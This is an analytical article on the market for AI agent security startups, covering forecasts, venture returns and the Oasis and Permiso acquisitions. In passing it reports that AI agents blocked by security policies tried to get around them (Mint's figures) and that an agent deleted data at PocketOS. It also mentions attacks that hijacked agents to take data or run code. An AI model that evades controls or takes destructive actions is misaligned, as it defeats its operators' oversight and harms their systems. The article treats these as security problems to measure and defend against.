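Market forecasts differ by a factor of 100 or more, partly because they count different things. The narrowest are Gartner's August forecast (2026) and one by Dell'Oro, another research firm, reported in ICT Business' *AI Security Market Forecast to Reach $8 Billion by 2030*. Gartner's May forecast (2026) and MarketsandMarkets' *AI Cybersecurity Market worth $95.25 billion by 2031* also count AI that defends ordinary systems. Security Boulevard's *Futurum Group Report Sees Cybersecurity Spending Reaching $521.7B by 2031* (2026) covers security of every kind. The largest figure comes from the description of the podcast on which Meftah told his story.

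| Source | Forecast | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, August | $4.8 billion in 2027, $7.7 billion in 2028 | Products that protect a company's own AI |
| Dell'Oro, in ICT Business | Nearly $8 billion in 2030 | Products that protect AI models, applications and agents |
| Gartner, May | $86 billion in 2027 | Protection for AI, plus security products that use AI |
| MarketsandMarkets | $95 billion in 2031 | AI used in security work, such as detecting threats |
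| Futurum, in Security Boulevard | $522 billion in 2031 | All cybersecurity |
| TechCrunch podcast | $800 billion to $1.2 trillion in 2031 | "AI security", with no definition |

Even Gartner's August figure covers more than agent security. Its $4.8 billion for 2027 includes $851 million for securing AI applications, $749 million for controlling how employees use AI, $462 million for governance platforms and $429 million for gateways. Gartner labels the remaining $2.3 billion, almost half, only as "other". The published table doesn't list agent security separately, so readers can't tell from it how much of the market belongs to companies like Zenity.

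Gartner's two forecasts are compatible because they cover different categories of spending. Software Strategies Blog (2026) breaks down the $51.3 billion that Gartner expected companies to spend on "AI cybersecurity" in 2026. About $48.5 billion goes on AI that helps to defend the company, such as software that sorts security alerts, and only $2.8 billion on protecting the company's AI. A startup that protects companies' AI and quotes the $51.3 billion total is therefore mostly counting spending on products it doesn't sell. Zec similarly explains Citi's investment in Straiker by citing a forecast that AI cybersecurity will grow from $25 billion to $94 billion by 2030. If that category resembles Gartner's, about a twentieth of it is relevant to Straiker.

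The trillion-dollar claim is harder to defend by changing the definition. Its lower end, $800 billion in 2031, is about one and a half times what Futurum expects the world to spend on all cybersecurity that year. To get there from Gartner's $7.7 billion in 2028, spending would have to grow almost fivefold every year for three years. A later post on Software Strategies Blog gives Gartner's figure for 2030 as $16 billion, which means growth of about 44% a year from 2028.

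If the claim were right, companies would also spend about as much on security as on the agents themselves. IDC puts spending on agentic AI at $1.3 trillion in 2029, according to the title of the release that Straiker cites. Companies don't usually spend as much on securing software as on the software itself. The range might include all AI products with some security function, or avoided losses, but without a definition investors can't use it to value a startup.

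Forecasts for new technologies can be far too low, and Gartner's figures are imprecise. In February it put spending on AI governance at $492 million for 2026, but its August table lists only $275 million for governance platforms that year. The February number may include consulting and other services. Gartner also has ties to the industry it measures. Avivah Litan, a senior Gartner analyst who pioneered its research on AI risk and security, advises Mint Security, although the August announcement quotes a different analyst. The Paypers included the August forecast in its report on Rein's funding, so the figure is already part of the case for investing.

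### What a tenfold return requires

If a venture fund pays $25 million for 20% of an agent security startup, the whole company is worth $125 million on paper, including the new cash. The startup will probably need more money, and the fund's stake shrinks each time the startup sells new shares. If it sells about 22.5% of the company in each of two later rounds, the fund's stake would fall from 20% to 12%.

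The fund wants ten times its money, which is $250 million. The price the company must fetch is

$250 million / 0.12 = about $2.08 billion

Without the later rounds, a sale at $1.25 billion would be enough. With a 12% stake, the fund needs a sale of about $208 million to get its $25 million back. A sale at $1 billion, the reported value of Cyera's deal for Oasis in July, would return $120 million, or 4.8 times the investment.

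Venture investors often have a liquidation preference, which can reduce their losses by letting them take back what they put in before the founders and employees are paid. If the startup sold for $150 million, the fund's 12% share would be worth $18 million, so it would take back its $25 million instead, provided that later investors with equal or better rights left enough. In a large sale, the fund earns more from its share, so the preference makes no difference.

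A fund aims this high because most startups disappoint. A fund might make ten investments of $25 million each, of which six return nothing, three return the original sum and one returns ten times as much. It would get back $325 million on $250 million, or 1.3 times its money, before fees and after perhaps eight years. If one of the six failures had instead returned tenfold, the fund would get back 2.3 times its money. It can therefore make sense for an investor to back a startup that they think will probably fail.

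If a buyer pays ten times annual recurring revenue, a sale price of $2.08 billion requires $208 million of that revenue, or 2.7% of the market Gartner expects in 2028. A buyer that badly wants the technology may accept much less revenue, as buyers of the first generation did, but the return then depends on finding such a buyer.

### Growth from an unknown starting point

The startups report high growth rates. WitnessAI reports that its annual recurring revenue grew by over 500% in a year, or more than sixfold. Straiker claims that its run-rate revenue grew more than fifteenfold in under a year. The Paypers reports that Rein's revenue has grown eightfold since January. Noma grew by over 1,300%, according to a newsletter from the investment firm MVP.

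None of these figures comes with a starting amount. If Straiker began at $200,000 a year, it reached about $3 million, and if it began at $2 million, it reached $30 million. DataTribe now considers a company with about $3 million in recurring revenue a strong Series A candidate, so Straiker could be anywhere from an ordinary candidate to an exceptional one. Companies also usually calculate run-rate revenue by scaling a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so one large new contract can inflate it sharply.

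Rein reports that its customer base grew fivefold and its revenue eightfold, so the average customer paid about 60% more than before. Mint reports recurring revenue "in the millions" rather than a growth multiple, which is vague but rules out very low revenue.

Private companies seldom publish their accounts, but the investors presumably saw them before investing. The growth multiples matter more to outsiders, who may take a fifteenfold rise as proof of a large market when it could come from ten new customers.

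### Vendors' research as proof of demand

The announcements also rely on the startups' own research. In Straiker's tests, 91% of successful attacks on office agents silently took data, and 36% of successful attacks on coding agents let the attacker run code. Both percentages leave out failed attacks, so they don't show how often attacks succeed. If only 11 of 1,000 attacks on office agents succeeded and 10 of those took data, the figure would still be 91%.

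A more basic problem is that Mint's figures for blocked agents conflict. Its announcement first says that a third of agents blocked by a simple security policy tried to get around it, and that one in five succeeded. Later in the same announcement, Andrei Brasoveanu of Accel, which invested in Mint, says that half tried and a quarter got through. If the success rates refer to the agents that tried, about 7 in 100 blocked agents got through by the first account and about 12 by the second. Mint doesn't explain the difference. Such behaviour is worth measuring, and the laboratories' own incidents show that it happens, but Mint's figures are too inconsistent to rely on much.

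AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons for AI tools, with about 6.7 million installations. It found some that impersonated Anthropic and OpenAI and could run arbitrary code, but Under30CEO doesn't report how many add-ons were malicious or how often those were installed. Rein's finding is more specific, though it concerns a single agent. Its researchers took over the shopping agent of one of the five largest American retailers.

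Even sound research of this type shows that agents have weaknesses but doesn't show that companies will pay these startups to deal with them. A company could instead narrow its agents' permissions, wait for Microsoft or Salesforce to fix their platforms, or accept the risk. Renewal rates would be better evidence of demand, since they would show whether customers paid for a product again after using it for a year.

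### Crowding

Dell'Oro counts nearly 60 vendors in a market it says has grown from virtually nothing. Many of them describe themselves in the same terms. WitnessAI calls itself the only vendor that can secure "every AI interaction, everywhere", while Zenity advertises the industry's first security platform for autonomous AI. Several of the companies in the table could give a buyer some way to find agents, limit them and block harmful actions.

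The market Gartner forecasts has room for only a few large winners. If 20 startups each needed $208 million in recurring revenue to justify a $2.08 billion price, they would need about $4.2 billion in total, which is more than half of Gartner's forecast for 2028 and about a quarter of its forecast for 2030. Large security and software companies will also want a share, and Gartner expects established vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways. Nolan names Microsoft, Google and the AI laboratories as possible future competitors for JetStream. JetStream co-founder Jared Phipps dismissed the worry and said that everybody should be focusing on governance.

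Some investors have backed more than one company in this field. MVP lists Ballistic, which incubated WitnessAI, and Glilot, which co-led Rein's round, among Noma's backers. George Kurtz personally invested in JetStream, and CrowdStrike, which he runs, had already bought Pangea, one of the earlier AI security startups.

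## Acquisitions: Oasis, Permiso and the question of who will own the controls

In the last week of July 2026, two companies announced they were buying startups that control or monitor non-human identities. Cyera, whose software finds and protects sensitive data, said it would buy Oasis Security for $1 billion. Two days later Okta, which sells sign-in and identity software, said it would buy Permiso Security. Both buyers wanted to offer companies control over their AI agents, but each had only some of the necessary parts.

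### Cyera and Oasis

Oasis sells software that finds a company's machine accounts, keys and tokens, works out who owns them, and grants or withdraws their access. James Hauswirth of the security services firm Cyderes said in CRN's *5 Things To Know About Cyera’s Deal To Acquire Oasis Security* that the difficult step has always been learning how an account is used before changing it. Deleting a key that looks old can break a system that still depends on it, such as payroll. Hauswirth says Oasis can tell whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI system is using a credential.

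Cyera could identify sensitive data but had less control over the accounts that reach it. Cyera's *One Platform to Secure the Agentic Enterprise* (2026) concedes that knowing your data isn't enough "if you can't govern who or what touches it". If a forgotten reporting script can still open a company's salary file, Cyera's software could recognise the file as sensitive and list the script's account among those with access. Oasis's software could find the account's owner and remove the access. With both, staff can deal first with the accounts that reach sensitive data such as salaries. At PocketOS, such an inventory might have flagged the token that Jer Crane had made for web domains, but only if it covered Railway and the files on a developer's machine.

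Cyera confirmed the $1 billion price to CRN. Calcalist's *Cyber unicorn Cyera acquires Oasis Security in $1 billion deal* estimated the cash part at about $700 million, with the rest in Cyera shares. That leaves roughly $300 million in shares, or 2.5% of Cyera at the $12 billion valuation from its June funding round. Cyera is private, so the sellers can't easily test that valuation by selling their shares. If Cyera turned out to be worth half as much, they would have received about $850 million.

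Cyera and Oasis had signed only a letter of intent in July, but they closed the deal in September, according to Globes' *Goldman Sachs invests $400m in Cyera*. When the companies announced the deal, Globes' *Cyera acquires Oasis Security for $1b* (2026) reported that Oasis would be an independent unit. But when the deal closed, Cyera renamed it Cyera Identity and described it as one pillar of its platform.

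In *Building The Next-Generation AI Security Platform*, Oasis's chief executive, Brickman (2026), promised customers that the product and its roadmap would continue. That is believable, since Cyera has just paid a great deal for them. But Brickman also mentions that Oasis had worked with other data security tools to learn what kind of data its customers had. A customer that used Oasis with one of those tools now gets its identity controls from a competitor of the company that makes the tool.

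Some investors were on both sides of the sale. Sequoia Capital's *Cyera and Oasis* says the firm backed Oasis at its Series A and had also backed Cyera. Accel also invested in both, and calls itself Cyera's largest backer. The $1 billion price is therefore weaker evidence of Oasis's value than an offer from a company with no shared investors would be. For example, a fund that owned 10% of Cyera and 20% of Oasis would lose $10 million through Cyera and gain $20 million through Oasis for every extra $100 million Cyera paid in cash. A fund that owned a larger share of Cyera than of Oasis would have the opposite incentive, and Cyera's other shareholders had good reason to resist overpaying.

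### Okta and Permiso

Permiso's software monitors what identities do after they sign in. It collects activity records from identity providers, cloud accounts and business applications, and raises an alert when a person, key or agent behaves unusually. Okta lacked much of this monitoring. Its live detection relied on sessions and identities within its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Okta to acquire Permiso Security in reported $200M identity security deal* (2026).

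Suppose an agent signs in normally through Okta, then finds a cloud key that Okta never issued and uses it to copy a storage folder. Okta might record only the sign-in. Permiso could detect the key being used and flag that the agent had never opened that folder before. But the alert may arrive after the copying has begun. Like Rein's baselines, it also depends on the agent's past behaviour having been acceptable.

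Permiso added agents to its product in September 2025. It has since introduced kill switches and SandyClaw, a sandbox that tests how an agent's add-ons and prompts behave before a company uses them. The design software company Autodesk adopted the agent tools in May 2026, and its chief trust officer endorsed the product in Okta's announcement (2026).

Okta didn't disclose what it paid for Permiso. One unnamed source told TechCrunch that the price was just under $200 million, nearly all in cash, and an Okta spokesperson didn't dispute this. Okta expected to complete the purchase by the end of October, but in a product announcement on 9 September, Okta (2026) already called Permiso a "recent acquisition". The deal had probably closed by then, though companies sometimes use the phrase for a deal they have only signed.

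The purchase was small for Okta, which reported free cash flow of $225 million for the quarter to 31 October, more than the reported price. Okta also said the deal would not change its financial guidance, which suggests that Permiso's sales were very small compared with the roughly $3.2 billion in revenue that Okta expects this year. Okta seems to have paid mainly for the technology and the people, including P0 Labs, a research team that gives away tools for finding intruders in cloud accounts.

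### The purchases of 2025

Larger security companies had already bought most of the best-known startups that protected AI models and chatbots. Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025. In August and September, SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security, F5 to buy CalypsoAI, Check Point to buy Lakera, and CrowdStrike to buy Pangea.

A startup's product can quickly become part of a larger one after an acquisition. Three months after buying Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks (2025) launched version 2.0 of Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform, and said the release completed Protect AI's integration. This may suit customers that already use Palo Alto's other products, but others may have to choose between buying more from Palo Alto and starting again with another startup.

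Some buyers made more than one acquisition. Palo Alto Networks also bought Portkey in 2026, this time to secure agents. Okta had bought Axiom Security, which manages access to especially sensitive systems, about a year before Permiso. When Cyera announced the Oasis deal, SecurityWeek (2026) had counted 230 cybersecurity acquisitions of all kinds that year. It ranked the Oasis deal second by size. SecurityWeek also reported Cisco's plan to buy WideField Security and SailPoint's plan to buy Entro.

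### One control for every maker's agents

Startups that want to stay independent argue that no company will use only one maker's agents. A bank might have Anthropic's coding agent on its developers' laptops, Microsoft's Copilot in its offices, Salesforce's agents in its sales department, and a fraud agent that its own engineers built on an OpenAI model. If each maker supplies its own controls, the bank has to write a rule such as "no customer records leave the bank" in four systems and collect four logs after an incident. A neutral product would let it write the rule once and stop every agent from one place. The bank could also replace a model without rebuilding its controls.

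A company that makes agents also has a conflict of interest in securing them, because strict defaults make a product more annoying to use and honest incident reports make it harder to sell. Salesforce, for example, did not add email to its list of actions needing confirmation until after Capsule's attack.

Rick Caccia, WitnessAI's chief executive, compares his company's ambition with what CrowdStrike, Splunk and Okta achieved. CrowdStrike protects computers, Splunk searches logs and Okta manages sign-ins, and each grew large by specialising in that one job while much bigger companies sold competing products. Okta is the most useful example. Microsoft sells sign-in software along with products that nearly every large company already has, yet Okta still built a business with billions in revenue, so customers will evidently pay for a specialist that works with everyone's software.

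But Splunk now belongs to Cisco, and CrowdStrike and Okta are now established companies that buy startups like Caccia's. Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, also makes the neutrality argument, saying that no vendor can secure agents alone and calling Okta's platform "independent and neutral". Okta is neutral in the sense that matters to the bank, because it doesn't sell a leading AI model or a cloud. A startup therefore needs another reason for customers to prefer it, such as a better product.

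Independence can also be temporary. A customer that bought from Oasis in March, when it was a specialist, would have had a division of Cyera, a data security company, as its supplier by the end of September. Cyera is itself a venture-backed startup, founded in 2021. The sale suggests that a startup may need to sell several kinds of control to stay independent.

### The tools companies already run

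The established companies can answer that an agent uses accounts, runs on computers and sends traffic over networks, all of which their customers already monitor. If an agent uses a stolen cloud key, staff want to see it in the same log as a person doing so, because the investigation is the same and one may have led to the other. A new vendor also needs access to sensitive systems, which gives attackers another possible way in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also want companies to manage agents within their existing security programmes.

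Established companies also have an advantage on price. Okta includes Agent SSO, which connects agents to business applications, at no extra cost for customers who use its employee sign-in product, according to MarketBeat's *What Okta (OKTA) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. A startup that charges for the same connection has to persuade those customers to pay for something they already have.

The acquisitions weaken this case. Okta bought Permiso because its existing tools couldn't detect enough of what happened outside its own systems. Joining the two products will take time, and Okta said in its July announcement that many of the benefits would follow "once integrated". A company that waits for its usual supplier may run agents for a year or more before it gets the promised controls.

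Existing tools also tend to lack the context of a task, such as the fact that the manager in the customer export example had asked only for Denver. That leaves room for a specialist if its product can judge the task reliably, but there is still no independent evidence that it can.

### Controls where the agent runs

The company that makes the model or the agent platform is best placed to know what the agent was told. It can read the standing instructions, the whole conversation and often the model's written reasoning, while an outside product may receive only the tool's name and a few details. It can also train the model to behave differently and repair the platform for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with ShareLeak.

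Some of these controls also cover agents from other makers. Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025 as a place where administrators can register agents, including those from other companies, and limit what they can access. Anthropic's Claude Code can submit each tool call to a check the customer chooses, which is how agent-guard works. Google's researchers helped design CaMeL, but it is a research design rather than a product ready for a sales department to use.

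Before an agent releases a payment or changes access permissions, Oracle's cloud can use biometrics to confirm that a real, identified person has approved the action. An agent would find it much harder to pass this check than to type a volume's name, the confirmation that Crane suggested after the PocketOS deletion. The person may still approve without thinking, and the check works only for services in Oracle's cloud.

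Repeated leaks from Copilot and Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the makers' controls have not been dependable enough to use alone. A company that builds its own agent on a maker's model may also not get all of those controls.

Even perfect controls of this type would leave gaps between suppliers. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had no reason to know how Railway handled backups, and Railway knew nothing about the agent's task. Railway provided the strongest remedy by making such deletions reversible.

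That case suggests dividing the work. The owner of a payment system or database is best placed to refuse or undo a dangerous request, and no other company can fully replace that check. A neutral company is well suited to keeping one list of agents, one set of rules and one log across all suppliers. Okta has an advantage there because it already knows the employees the agents act for. A startup's best opening is with customers who use agents from many makers and can't wait for Okta to finish combining its products.

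### What the sellers' investors earned

The known prices set an upper limit on investors' average returns. Oasis had raised $195 million, so a $1 billion sale would have returned 5.1 times that amount if investors had owned the whole company. Permiso had raised $28.5 million, and the same calculation gives about 7 times at the reported price. The true averages must be lower because founders and employees also own shares.

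The earliest investors may have done much better, since they normally pay far less per share. The later ones can't have made the tenfold return that venture funds hope for. Investors in Permiso's $18.5 million round in April 2024 would have needed to own more than 92% of the company to make ten times their money. Oasis raised $120 million in March 2026, and ten times that is more than Cyera paid for the whole company. Investors in that round made a profit only if it valued Oasis at less than $1 billion, in which case they made it in about six months.

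Both sales were still good results for young companies, and they give other investors a reason to expect buyers for their own startups. But a buyer may pay to fill a gap in its product range, to hire a team or to buy the startup before a rival does, whether or not the product has prevented any harm. Evidence of prevention would have to come from customers, such as how many unneeded permissions they removed and whether their agents then caused fewer incidents.

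The acquirers say customer demand is still at an early stage. Cyera's chief executive, Yotam Segev, said in September that most current buyers are early adopters and that other companies may need several more years, although Cyera had just signed its first customer paying over $10 million a year. Okta more than doubled its number of customers for AI products in the quarter to October, and one large customer committed several million dollars to its agent product alone. But McKinnon told investors on 1 December that the agent business was not yet material and that "the momentum is really not from the AI products". He expects the agent business to become large enough for Okta to disclose its size sometime in the next fiscal year, which starts in February 2027.
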